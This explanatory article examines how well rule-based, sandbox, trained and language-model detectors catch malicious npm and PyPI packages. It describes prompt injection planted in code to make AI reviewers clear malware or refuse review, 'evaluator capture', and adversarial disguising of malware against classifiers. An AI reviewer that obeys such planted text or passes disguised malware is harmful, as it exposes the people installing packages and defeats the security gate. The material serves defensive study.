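# Can AI code reviewers be trusted when the code is written to deceive them?

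## What a package reviewer reads and decides

AI code reviewers are machine-learning systems that read software before people install it or merge it into their own, and report whether it is harmful or faulty. Most programs use packages, which are bundles of code that other people publish for anyone to download, and a package usually needs other packages, called its dependencies. Few developers read all of that code. An average JavaScript package implicitly trusts 79 third-party packages, according to a figure cited in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

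Packages are published in registries, public stores that accept uploads from almost anyone. The largest is npm, for JavaScript; PyPI serves Python. Some uploads are malicious packages, which somebody built or altered to harm whoever installs them, often by stealing passwords and access keys. GitHub, the company that runs npm, reported in April 2026 that npm receives more than 30,000 packages a day and that hundreds of them contain malicious code. People can't read that many, so software reads them first. Some programs apply fixed rules. Others are classifiers, models trained on labelled examples to score a package from its measured features. More recently, security teams have begun asking general language models to read the code. The particular difficulty of this job is that the code's author may know a machine will read it, and may write it to deceive that machine.

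### From upload to installation

Suppose the maintainer of a small date-formatting library uploads a new version to npm. GitHub says that if the project has turned on staged publishing, an option since May 2026, the version waits until a person approves it with a second login factor. This stops a thief who has stolen only the project's automated upload key, but it doesn't require anyone to read the code.

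The registry then runs its own check. Under the change announced in GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), npm scans each new version before anyone can install it, typically within about five minutes, and then publishes it, holds it for manual review or blocks it. A rule like this, which turns review results into a decision to install, merge, block or escalate, is called a gate. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the gate but objects that GitHub gave no detection method, catch rate or false-alarm rate. GitHub said in April that a person confirmed detections, and the article infers from the five-minute figure that this can no longer be true. That inference is weaker than the objection about missing details, because a doubtful package can wait for manual review while the rest go through. The announcement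 does leave open whether a person confirms an outright block.

Once the version is public, projects that use the library can adopt it. Many rely on Dependabot, GitHub's updating tool, which opens a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code that others can inspect before merging it. Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited until a release is three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes, so that outsiders have time to notice a bad release. The pull request gives a human or AI reviewer another chance to inspect the update.

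Until recently, the most dangerous moment was when somebody installed the library, because of install hooks, which are scripts that a package manager runs automatically during installation. In npm, these are preinstall, install and postinstall, and they run in that order. According to npm's *scripts* documentation, the only good reason to use the first two is to compile code on the machine that will use it. Hooks run with the user's full privileges, so they can read any file the user can. Guo and colleagues cite an estimate that only 2.2% of packages declare any hooks.

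npm has since changed the default. Version 12 of its installer, which GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July, runs no dependency's hooks unless the project has explicitly allowed them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that the block also covers a compilation step that npm used to start by itself for some packages that declared no script at all. Socket, a security company, had seen attackers use that step to get past scanners that watched only the declared scripts. Developers now approve hooks package by package, and npm by default ties each approval to the version the developer reviewed. It also offers a command that approves everything pending at once, so an approval on file is no proof that anyone looked.

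Python works differently. pip's *Secure installs* warns that pip, the standard installer, by default runs arbitrary code from the packages it installs. This happens because some packages arrive as source code, which pip has built by a program that the package specifies, as pip's *Build System Interface* explains. Others arrive as wheels, ready-built archives that pip only unpacks. Unpacking runs no package code, but such code can run soon afterwards. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* describes code that runs when a program imports the package, and files that run every time Python starts. JavaScript has the same gap, since blocking a hook doesn't stop code that runs when an application loads the library.

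A malicious release of LiteLLM, a popular Python package, ran at startup in this way in March 2026. PyPI relies heavily on outside researchers who scan uploads and on reports from users. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and PyPI quarantined the release after 2 hours 32 minutes, by which time people and automated systems had downloaded the bad versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs fetched whatever version was newest. It advises waiting a few days before installing new releases and keeping a lock file, which records a hash (a digital fingerprint) of every package file the project has accepted. A matching hash shows that the file is the one somebody recorded, but not that the file is harmless.

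If a malicious version gets past review, Dependabot can raise an alert once the package is known to be malicious. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* describes extending those alerts to eight package ecosystems.

### What the reviewer sees, and who controls it

The artifact under review is a package, a new version of one, or a proposed code change with its description. A reviewer may get some or all of the following.

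| Material | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Code | The publisher, or the contributor who proposes the change |
| Comments in the code | The same person |
| Manifest: name, version, dependencies, install hooks | The publisher |
| Documentation | The publisher |
| Difference between two versions | A tool computes it, but the publisher supplies the new version |
| Description of a change | The contributor |
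| Observed behaviour | The reviewer's side runs the code and records the result; the author decides what the code does when it runs |

A possible attacker writes nearly everything a package reviewer reads. Comments have no effect when the program runs, but a language model reads them along with the rest of the file.

The manifest is also the publisher's own statement, though it looks more like a record of facts. After a security audit, PyPI (2026) disclosed that it holds two sets of metadata for each wheel, one from the upload form and one from inside the file, and never compares them. pip uses the copy inside the file, so a security tool that uses the other copy could miss dependencies that pip installs. PyPI has accepted this for now because the audit rated the severity low and a fix would require changing the core of how it handles uploads.

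npm's July announcement added one more text of this kind. Some honest packages, such as tools for testing security, resemble malware to a scanner. Their publishers must now declare this and include a file that explains the legitimate use, which GitHub's staff consult when they review the package. The declaration does not guarantee publication, and rightly so: it is an author's account of the author's own code, and deserves about as much trust as a comment.

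Some evidence is harder for an author to fake. A reviewer can run the package in a sandbox, an isolated environment, to see what it does instead of relying on its documentation, although code can detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful there. The registry also has a record of how a release was published. Under trusted publishing, a project's build service proves its identity with a short-lived token, so there is no stored key to steal, and GitHub notes that people investigate when a package suddenly stops using this method. An attacker who has taken over the build service could keep using trusted publishing and avoid that scrutiny.

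### Malware, vulnerabilities and approvals

Reviewers do three different jobs with this material, and product names tend to blur them.

Finding malicious packages is largely a matter of judging purpose. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that maintains a public list of such packages, counts a package as malicious if, among other grounds, installing or using it would call for an incident response. It excludes vulnerability reports from the list. Malicious packages also have their own identifiers. In OpenSSF's *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API*, LiteLLM has a malware number as well as its ordinary security advisories. Guo and colleagues say the job is hard because of the gap between capability and intent. A build script and a backdoor can use the same function call to start another program, so a reviewer can't tell them apart from the call alone.

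A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, whether someone introduced it by accident or on purpose. To find one, a reviewer asks what an outsider could make the code do. The flaw may be missing code, such as a permission check that nobody wrote.

Vendors disagree about how much of the decision to approve a code change to hand over to AI. Anthropic's *Code Review* sends several AI agents over a pull request and the surrounding code to look for bugs and security flaws, checks their candidate findings, and posts comments graded by severity. It neither approves nor blocks pull requests; approval is "still a human call", according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Since September 2026, GitHub has allowed administrators to let its Copilot reviewer submit approvals, according to *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). GitHub's documentation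 says these approvals satisfy a project's approval rule "the same way a teammate's approval would". The feature is off by default, administrators can confine it to certain file paths, and any new commit cancels the approval.

Success at one of these jobs is weak evidence of success at the others. A detector that has learned to recognise password theft in whole packages hasn't been trained to spot a missing check in a ten-line change. A bug finder could correctly report that a data-stealing script contains no bugs. Even within one job, the available number may not measure how well a tool catches deception. Anthropic reports that the share of its own pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it started using its reviewer. That increase doesn't show how many deliberately hidden flaws the reviewer would catch.

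### Counting the mistakes

Researchers score detectors on packages they already know to be malicious or benign. In a hypothetical example, a detector examines 1,000 packages, 100 of them malicious.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of malicious items that the detector flags (90 of 100, or 90%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious (90 of 135, or about 67%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags (45 of 900, or 5%). The same definitions apply to vulnerabilities, with "vulnerable" in place of "malicious".

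F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to about 77% here. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A detector that flagged all 1,000 packages would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%, so its F1 would be 18%, whereas a plain average would be 55%.

F1 excludes the 855 harmless packages that the detector correctly let through, so a registry can't use it to estimate how many honest publishers the detector will delay. That number depends on the false positive rate and how many packages are reviewed. GitHub calculates that a false positive rate of even 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases every day. Precision drops as malware becomes rarer among the packages reviewed, even if the detector stays the same.

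### Why instructions and evidence run together

A language model that reviews a package is first given instructions, which may say that it is a malware analyst and should report whether the following file is dangerous. The scanning program then pastes in the file, as Cohen (2026) explains in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*. Some reviewers also add other text. Anthropic's, for instance, inserts a project's own review rules as its highest-priority instructions. The model receives all this as one sequence of tokens, which are small pieces of text, and produces its answer by predicting what comes next.

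Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve it. The name resembles that of SQL injection, an old attack in which a website treats text typed by a visitor as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command.

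David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because the technology itself does not distinguish data from instructions. Developers can mark the file as data or train the model to favour its real instructions, but neither measure changes this. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. Models do not obey every sentence they read, and several of those that Cohen tested pointed out the planted text and the malware beneath it. But models sometimes fail to do this, and an adaptive attacker, one who adjusts to the particular reviewer, can search for those failures.

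### Evaluator capture

Evaluator capture happens when a package's author influences a reviewer's verdict or actions through choices that don't change what the code does. Depending on what the code does is not capture, since the code is the evidence. Prompt injection is one route to capture. Another may be a false comment that gives the reviewer no instructions but makes a dangerous function sound routine.

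In the most familiar form, the reviewer declares a malicious package clean. This counts as an ordinary miss and lowers measured recall, but only if the test collection includes packages written to deceive AI reviewers. A collection of malware whose authors never considered AI readers will not reveal the problem.

Capture can also leave the reviewer with no verdict, because the model refuses to continue or the review crashes or times out. Cohen describes a real npm package containing text written to provoke a refusal. Such cases can be left out of the statistics. Suppose 20 of the 100 malicious packages in the example had stopped the review, and the detector had flagged 72 of the other 80. Its recall would still be 90% of the packages it judged, but only 72% of those it was given. The gate determines what happens to a package with no verdict. Cohen advises sending the file to other tools or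 a person, and never counting a refusal as a pass. Anthropic's reviewer marks a failed or timed-out run as neutral, which blocks nothing. This is consistent with a tool that never blocks anything, but a project that builds its own gate on the findings has to distinguish a review that found nothing from one that did not finish.

The remaining form is an unwanted action, which requires a reviewer that can do more than write a report. If a model can run commands, call other services or use stored credentials, an attacker who steers it may be able to use those powers too. David C's rule of thumb is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the same tools. The power to approve changes carries the same risk. When Copilot only comments, whoever reads the comment can still reject a verdict that the attacker has manipulated. But if Copilot's approval counts towards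 the merge rule and the project requires only one approval, the wrong verdict can be enough to let the change in.

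## Rules, sandboxes and trained classifiers: how they work and how they score

Many programs that check packages for malware match patterns, trace data, run the package or compute a score, without relying on a language model's verdict. They don't interpret sentences addressed to the reviewer. But harmless and malicious code call the same functions, so a detector still has to infer the author's intent from what the package can do. Guo and colleagues compared 11 detectors on one collection of npm packages and attribute most of the errors to how the detectors make this inference.

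### Pattern rules

A rule-based scanner searches a package's files for certain patterns in the text or code and reports each match. The crudest rules flag code for what it could do, whether or not it is malicious. Packj's static mode, which reads the code without running it, flags any package that uses one of 56 listed JavaScript functions. It misses almost no malware, but it also flags most legitimate packages. Microsoft's OSSGadget searches for the names of download commands and reports them even in documentation and comments, where they do nothing.

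GuardDog, a free scanner from Datadog, is more selective. The version Guo and colleagues tested ignores install hooks known to be legitimate and also checks facts outside the code, such as whether a package's name imitates a popular one, as OpenSSF's *GuardDog* article describes. It caught over 94% of packages that steal data or run system commands, but only 7% of those that assemble and execute code at runtime, because its rules didn't cover that behaviour.

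Datadog's *Introducing GuardDog 3.0* (2026) says the tool's old rules fitted particular examples of malware too closely, which made new malware harder to spot. The current version raises a package's risk score when one file contains both a capability and a threat indicator, such as a suspicious domain or the name of a sensitive file. PyPI's *GuardDog* page explains that neither is enough alone, because a network library ought to make network requests and a suspicious string may be test data.

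A scanner that takes no instructions can still be attacked. Researchers reported flaws in GuardDog that could have let a crafted package write files or run code on the scanning machine, so GuardDog now unpacks and scans packages in a sandbox with no network access.

### Tracing data to the network

Data-flow tracing, or taint analysis, follows information through a program. The user writes a query that specifies the sources (such as a function that returns the computer's name), the sinks (such as a function that sends a web request) and any barriers where the trace should stop. The tool reports a source and a sink if it finds a path between them. CodeQL, a widely used engine, turns the program into a database and runs the query on that database. According to *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (2026), CodeQL follows data through ordinary code by itself but relies on explicit models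 of what libraries do with the data, so a missing model can stop the trace.

Code that sends private data over the network is better evidence of malicious intent than code that only reads private data or only uses the network. A detector's designers choose how much evidence to require. GENIE, a detector built on CodeQL, has a query for data theft that requires at least three kinds of system information to reach the same web request. Few legitimate packages do that, but the query misses malware that sends only one or two kinds.

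Tracing also fails when the JavaScript runs the whole attack through a system command, because the network request then happens outside the code under analysis. And 21.2% of the malicious packages in the Guo collection had no malicious JavaScript. Their attacks were in an install hook in the manifest, and npm 12 no longer runs such hooks by default.

### Running the package

A sandbox runs a package and records its behaviour. *Pack-A-Mal* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenSSF's package-analysis tool does this. The tool installs, imports and executes the package in an isolated container, and logs the commands the package runs, the files it opens and the addresses it contacts. A run lasts ten seconds by default.

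The log doesn't show whether a package is malicious, so a person or a program has to decide. In *Towards Classifying Benign And Malicious Packages Using Machine Learning*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained standard models on counts of the commands, domains and addresses in the logs of 1,170 malicious and 999 popular npm packages. The best models wrongly flagged 2–3% of the harmless packages and missed about 18% of the malicious ones.

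OpenSourceMalware doubts that npm's five-minute scan allows enough time for meaningful sandboxing. Packj's sandbox mode took about 18 seconds per package in the Guo timing test, so a single run would fit, but it may reveal little. Even malware that doesn't check for a sandbox can delay its attack or stay idle until an application calls a particular function. If the attacker's server has gone offline, the program may crash before it does anything incriminating.

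*PyFEX* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found environment checks or unusual entry points in 59% of 2,961 malicious Python packages. Given only package-analysis logs, GPT-5 reached 50.0% precision and 45.2% recall on a test set that was half malicious, which is no better than chance. Adding static evidence raised precision to 93.6% and recall to 83.8%.

Their own system uses forced execution. They altered the Python interpreter so that it follows both branches of every condition, substitutes a made-up object when an operation fails, and calls functions that nothing else has called. A language model then judges the execution log. The reported precision is 99.1% and the recall 99.9%, but these figures probably make the system look better than it is. Before comparing tools, the team checked its own detector's apparent errors, found 112 harmless packages labeled malicious, and removed them. The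 corrections look right, and the dataset's maintainers accepted them, but a similar check of the other tools' errors might have raised their scores too.

A more complete log doesn't show what the author intended, either. Packj's sandbox mode caught 95.47% of the Guo malware, but it also flagged 4,656 of the 7,288 harmless packages, because legitimate software starts programs and opens connections too.

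### Classifiers over features and graphs

A trained classifier works from numbers computed from the package. SAP, for example, computes 140 of them, and its decision-tree version checks them against a series of thresholds to label the package "malicious" or "benign". Its developers set those thresholds by training the tree on 102 malicious samples, and it flags few packages that don't closely resemble those samples.

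The choice of features matters a great deal. About 65% of SAP's features only count files by extension. Two others that sound more useful, the counts of dangerous words and of encoded text, were higher in harmless packages than in malicious ones. MalPacDetector uses just 24 yes-or-no features related to security, and three learning algorithms trained on them got nearly the same F1.

Counts throw away how the parts of a program connect, so some classifiers use graphs instead. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection*, build a graph with a node for the package, each file and each function. Edges record which file contains a function, which functions call each other, and what each file imports. A language model assigns every function a role, such as network communication, and smaller models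 turn its code and description into a vector, a list of numbers. Each node *v* then updates its vector *h* from its neighbours *u*:

new *h*(*v*) = σ( average over *u* of [ α · *W* · *h*(*u*) ] + Θ · *h*(*v*) )

The weights α and *W* depend on the kind of edge, and Θ controls how much of the node's own vector is kept. All three are learned in training, while σ is a fixed non-linear function. After two rounds, the vector of a function that sends data also contains information about the functions that collected that data. The system averages all the vectors and converts the result into a probability that the package is malicious. To locate the malicious function, it deletes functions one at a time and measures how far the probability falls. This method found the right function in 287 of 300 packages.

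The system's F1 was 97.12%, or 92.32% without the processing based on function roles. A language model assigns those roles by reading the attacker's source code, so misleading text in the code could still affect this classifier. Graph detectors can also fail on large or complex packages. The F1 of MPHunter, an earlier graph detector in the same comparison, fell from 92.08% on packages with at most one import to 42.78% on packages with more than a hundred.

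### Eleven detectors on the same packages

Developers usually test a detector on their own data, which makes published scores hard to compare. Guo and colleagues ran 11 tools in 16 variants on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 benign packages. They took the malware from five academic datasets and from security advisories, using mirror sites to recover copies that npm had deleted. For the benign set, they used the latest versions of heavily downloaded packages.

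Removing duplicates and empty placeholders left 7,787 supposedly malicious versions. Three experts reviewed each one and kept it if at least two agreed that it did something recognisably malicious. All three agreed in 97.4% of cases, and their chance-corrected agreement score was 0.78, where 1 is perfect. They rejected 1,367 versions, more than one in six, which suggests that some of the labels earlier studies relied on were wrong.

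However, the three experts spent a combined 287 hours on the check, or a little over two minutes per package, because they used GuardDog and OSSGadget to find sensitive operations and judged the code only at those places. If neither tool located a payload, the experts could have discarded a malicious package, which would raise both tools' measured recall. They can't have discarded every malicious package the tools missed, since 68 packages that neither tool flagged stayed in the collection.

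| Detector | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj static | Pattern rules | 50.41% | 98.69% | 66.73% |
| OSSGadget | Pattern rules | 50.41% | 91.56% | 65.02% |
| GuardDog | Rules and data-flow tracing | 96.99% | 89.92% | 93.32% |
| GENIE | Data-flow tracing | 99.76% | 46.14% | 63.10% |
| Packj trace | Sandbox | 56.82% | 95.47% | 71.24% |
| SAP decision tree | Classifier over features | 99.88% | 65.62% | 79.21% |
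| MalPacDetector (SVM) | Classifier over features | 98.00% | 73.81% | 84.20% |
| ProfMal | Classifier over behaviour graphs | 97.55% | 77.45% | 86.34% |

Only IntelGuard, a language-model tool, beat GuardDog's F1, with 95.98%.

The scores in the table differ according to whether a tool looks for capability or intent. Packj and OSSGadget flag capabilities and raise so many false alarms that the malware is hard to pick out, while GENIE and the SAP tree require so much evidence that they miss a third to a half of the malware. F1 overstates how well the low scorers do. Because 47% of the collection is malicious, a program that flagged every package would have an F1 of about 64%, slightly above GENIE's and just below OSSGadget's.

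Guo and colleagues' own breakdown casts doubt on their claim that data-flow tracing explains GuardDog's balance. Two of GuardDog's 22 rules produced over 90% of its detections. Those rules look for abused install scripts and suspicious web addresses, and neither rule obviously requires data-flow tracing. A simpler explanation is that most npm malware abuses install scripts, as 72.21% of the malicious versions did.

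Detection was also easier when a package did several malicious things. The SAP tree caught 3.2% of packages that collected data without sending it anywhere, but 79.3% of those that also sent it out. Credential theft was harder for most tools to detect, since login libraries use the same functions.

The tool with the highest F1 isn't necessarily the best one for a registry. Suppose 300 of npm's 30,000 daily packages are malicious (GitHub says "hundreds" without giving an exact number). At their benchmark error rates, GuardDog would catch about 270 of them and raise about 730 false alarms, while the SAP tree would catch about 197 and raise about 20 false alarms. A registry that blocks packages automatically might well prefer the SAP tree, if those error rates held on new uploads.

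### Simpler malware and ageing classifiers

Detection scores might drop over time. The SAP tree caught 87.15% of malware published in 2021 but 39.49% of malware published in 2023. ProfMal's score fell from 90.42% to 65.93% over the same period.

Guo and colleagues conclude that malware had become simpler and so looked more like ordinary code. The average number of sensitive function calls per malicious package fell from 12.52 in 2021 to 6.82 in 2023, and disguised code became less common between 2022 and 2023. A classifier that had learned to associate malware with encoded text and long chains of suspicious calls therefore had fewer of these signs to detect.

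The explanation fits these figures, but the study kept every tool's settings fixed, so it doesn't show how much a classifier would recover if its developers retrained it on newer malware. ProfMal's score also fell, despite newer training data and much richer features, which suggests that retraining alone would not fully restore SAP's performance. Packj's static mode stayed above 97% in every period, but that is less impressive given that it also flags 86% of harmless packages.

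Guo and colleagues found no evasion technique in 80.3% of the malicious versions across the whole collection. They attribute this to the lack of mandatory scanning before publication, since plain attacks worked and few attackers tried anything else. npm now scans packages before release, which gives attackers a new reason to use evasion. The 80.3% figure may be too high, because the researchers searched for evasion with 53 patterns and had an expert review only the matches, so they would have missed any technique that fitted none of the patterns.

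### When a second detector helps

A gate that combines two detectors can block a package if either one flags it, which raises recall but lets in both tools' false alarms. It can instead block a package only if both flag it, which reduces false alarms but misses any malicious package that either tool missed.

Flagging a package when either of two tools flags it helps if the second tool catches malware the first missed without adding many false alarms. GuardDog and IntelGuard together reached an F1 of 96.72%, slightly better than IntelGuard alone. Combining the SAP decision tree with the SAP random forest doesn't help, because both use the same 140 features and miss almost the same packages.

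But combining tools that disagree doesn't always improve results. GuardDog and Packj's static mode often disagree. Counting a version as malicious when either tool flagged it could catch at most the 647 malicious versions that GuardDog had missed, but it added 6,015 false alarms and cut precision from 97% to 50%. Requiring both tools to flag a version raised precision slightly above GuardDog's own, to 97.39%, but lowered F1 slightly, to 93.04%.

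Flagging every package that either IntelGuard or MalPacDetector flagged gave the best accuracy of any pair, 97.21%. This figure may be unreliable because the paper's results for MalPacDetector are inconsistent. The paper reports 73.81% recall for the tool alone but 87.27% when Packj must agree with it, and requiring agreement cannot raise recall. The two calculations must have used different results or different packages.

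Combining tools can also save money. GuardDog took 2.55 seconds per package, so Guo and colleagues suggest running it on every package and sending only those it flags to a slower language model. This also removes false alarms, but malware that GuardDog misses never reaches the model.

### Popular packages and malware that somebody already caught

Guo and colleagues chose popular benign packages partly because any hidden malware in them would probably have been found already, and partly because they are a hard test. Chainguard's *Taming bad Python packages* supports the second reason. It reports that the checks PyPI used at the time raised alerts on more than a third of 1,430 popular packages but on only about 15% of 986 random ones. Large programs contain more code that can match a rule.

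This argument is weaker for trained classifiers. If all the harmless examples are large, polished projects, a classifier can learn to treat polish as a sign of safety and wrongly flag small amateur packages. Gao and colleagues partly removed this clue by matching their benign packages to the malware by file size. Popular packages also don't include some kinds of harmless code. When *MalGuard* (2025) tried a classifier on new PyPI uploads, 25 of its 31 false alarms were user-uploaded test demos. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that precision on rarely downloaded packages may differ from what they measured.

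The malicious half has a bias that is harder to fix. It contains only samples that somebody caught, so recall on it measures agreement with past detection. Malware that nobody has noticed is missing from the denominator and is presumably better hidden.

Attackers also publish the same payload under many names, so a single rule can detect hundreds of copies and inflate a tool's recall. Wang and colleagues cut 10,920 Python samples to 2,961 by removing mislabelled packages and near-copies. GuardDog's recall was 77.0% on the remaining samples, against 89.92% in the npm study, which removed only 262 duplicate entries. The different registry may account for some of the gap. Datadog now groups similar samples before it evaluates GuardDog so that duplicates don't distort the results.

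In the worst case, a package's rating already reflects that somebody caught it. *SourceBroken* (Montaruli, Ponta and colleagues, 2025) examined SourceRank, a popularity and quality rating that some researchers use to pick trustworthy packages. With the best cut-off, SourceRank separated malicious from harmless packages in an existing benchmark with an F1 of 94.5%, but the same cut-off gave an F1 of 3.66% on packages newly uploaded to PyPI. One of the rating's 18 components subtracts five points once a registry has removed a package, and registries had removed all the malware in the benchmark. Five months after the new uploads, the rating showed only 6 of 210 malicious packages as removed. Correcting that component by hand raised F1 to 80%, but a package loses those points only after the registry has removed it, when nobody can install it from there.

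## Trained classifiers on live uploads and on disguised malware

Four-fifths of the malware in the npm benchmark contained no attempt at evasion, and nearly half of the benchmark's packages were malicious. On a real registry, an attacker can disguise a package to evade the specific classifier that will check it, and very few uploads are malicious. Tests on Python packages show that both differences make trained classifiers perform much worse.

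### Disguised malware still has to work

A trained classifier's verdict depends only on a package's features, such as the number of network calls in its code. The quickest way to test whether someone could fool the classifier is to alter those features and see if the verdict changes. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) calls this a feature-space attack. In a problem-space attack, the tester alters the actual program, extracts its features again and runs the classifier on them.

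A real attacker can't directly edit the numbers that a classifier reads from a program. Suppose a package steals passwords and sends them to a server. A tester might find that the classifier passes it once the count of network calls is set to zero, but that doesn't show that a working password stealer could have that count. According to the survey, the step from program to features usually can't be reversed, so an attacker who finds numbers that fool the classifier still doesn't know what program to write. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) points out that changes also have side effects, so an edit that lowers one suspicious number may raise another.

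*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) sets out what a realistic test requires. The tester may use only changes that an attacker could make. The altered program must still do what the original did, look plausible, and stay disguised after any clean-up the detector performs before its analysis. Without the requirement that the program still work, a broken and therefore harmless file can count as a successful evasion.

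*MalGuard* ran both kinds of test on one detector. Random noise in the features cut the F1 of the worst of its four models to 75.7%. When the researchers instead altered the malicious packages, leaving the harmful code in place, the lowest F1 was 91.1%, and it stayed above 84% when they altered the packages more heavily. Noise can erase the trace of a function that the malware needs, so the noise test may make a detector look weaker than it is. The package test was more realistic but mild, because the researchers chose their alterations at random instead of searching for ones that fooled the detector, and they retrained the models afterwards. An adaptive attacker would search for alterations that fool a model already in use.

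### Evidence from Windows programs

Researchers studied this problem in Windows malware years before they studied it in packages. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) describes one of the first general methods, from 2017, which altered malware only in ways that kept it working. Several commercial antivirus products missed the altered files, even though the researchers used no knowledge of how those products worked.

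Early methods for evading malware classifiers needed many attempts, and some had to run the malware after each change to check that it still worked. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) introduced a method that avoids both problems. It got past two popular classifiers with few attempts, even when they returned only a verdict and no score. Keeping a model secret therefore gives limited protection if attackers can submit files and see what happens to them.

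In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same programs, all from 2017 or earlier, and compared them. They measured F1 on other programs from the same dataset as the training programs and on programs from 2019 to 2022. They also measured how much altered malware each detector still caught as the alterations grew, and converted the result into a robustness score between 0 and 1.

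| Detector | F1, same dataset | F1, later programs | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmberGBDT (decision trees on hand-designed features) | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn (neural network on raw bytes) | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| MalConv (neural network on raw bytes) | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| ResNet18 (neural network on the file as an image) | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

EmberGBDT and MalConv score about the same on an ordinary test, but MalConv fails against altered malware. Ponte and colleagues conclude that hand-designed features still beat learning from raw bytes. Their conclusion rests on a single feature-based model, though, and BBDnn, which doesn't use such features, did almost as well under attack.

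Some of the 30 models come with a mathematical guarantee that sufficiently small changes to a file can't alter the verdict, but an attacker can often make larger changes. None of these models placed in the top two, even though their test was easier. They faced only malware altered to fool other models, because attacking them directly took too much computation.

### Packages altered to fool one detector

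*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) tested Python package detectors on code disguised with an off-the-shelf tool. Recall fell from 78.05% to 46.88% for SAP's random forest and from 94.42% to 81.49% for GuardDog. The paper reports that all three SAP classifiers lost 20–30% of their accuracy, but its results show a loss of that size only for the random forest. The other two lost five and seven percentage points, and were already poor before the code was disguised. The tool didn't tailor its disguises to the detector, so these figures don't show what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

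Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, simulated such an attacker. They started from the SAP classifier and added features, including counts of suspicious call sequences, signs of disguise and 215 security-related functions. They trained and tested three kinds of model on 3,190 malicious and 3,368 harmless Python packages. The best was XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They trained on four-fifths of the packages, tested on the rest, and repeated this until every package had been tested.

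These models give each package a score and flag those that score above a threshold chosen by whoever runs the model. The researchers set every threshold to allow a 1% false positive rate. A search program then repeatedly altered each malicious test package to get the lowest score it could from the model being tested.

| Detector | Recall, original malware | Recall, disguised malware |
|---|---|---|
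| GuardDog | 6.63% | 1.00% |
| Decision tree | 69.14% | 4.60% |
| Random forest | 90.54% | 12.10% |
| XGBoost | 95.27% | 24.30% |
| XGBoost with adversarial training | 95.64% | 86.81% |

XGBoost went from missing one malicious package in twenty to missing three in four. GuardDog scored 1.00% on disguised malware, the score a program would get by flagging 1% of all packages at random.

The search used the model's score after every change, which an attacker uploading to a registry normally can't see, so 24.30% is a pessimistic figure for a private detector. It is more realistic for a public one, because an attacker can download the detector and run the same search. Some of the disguised malware may also have stopped working. The researchers used only changes that should preserve a program's behaviour, and confirmed this with software tests and on some real malicious packages, but they did not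 run every altered package.

### Training on disguised malware

Adversarial training is the usual remedy. Developers generate disguised malware, label it as malicious, and retrain the model with it included. They could alter feature values instead, which takes less work. But *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) notes that the altered values may not correspond to any real malware, even when they respect known dependencies between features. Montaruli and colleagues trained on altered packages.

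Retraining XGBoost on disguised malware raised its recall on such malware to 86.81%, about 3.6 times the original figure, without lowering its recall on ordinary malware in the benchmark. For the test, the researchers ran a new search for disguises against the retrained model, so the simulated attacker could adapt to the defence. But the search used the same set of alterations as the training examples, so the 86.81% measures resistance to kinds of disguise the developers had anticipated. An attacker who invents another kind could do much better.

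### Eighty days of PyPI uploads

The researchers also ran the models on 122,398 releases that people uploaded to PyPI between October and December 2024. To decide which were malicious, they used the lists of known malware kept by OpenSSF and PyPI, and checked the packages that their detectors reported. The model without adversarial training produced these results, again with the false positive rate held to 1%. (The published counts add up to two fewer than the stated total.)

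| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 242 | 112 | 354 |
| Harmless | 1,210 | 120,832 | 122,042 |

Recall was 68.36%, far below the 95.27% that the same type of model achieved on the benchmark, even though nobody had disguised these packages to fool this particular model. True recall may be even lower, because the table counts unnoticed malware as harmless.

The choice of features also mattered more on the live uploads than on the benchmark. Using SAP's original features instead of the extended set lowered XGBoost's recall by about two points on the benchmark, to 93.00%, and by about 24 points on the live uploads, to 44.07%.

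Precision was worse still. Only 242 of the 1,452 flagged releases were malicious, or 16.7%, because malware was so rare among the uploads. If *p* is the share of releases that are malicious, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate, then

precision = *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

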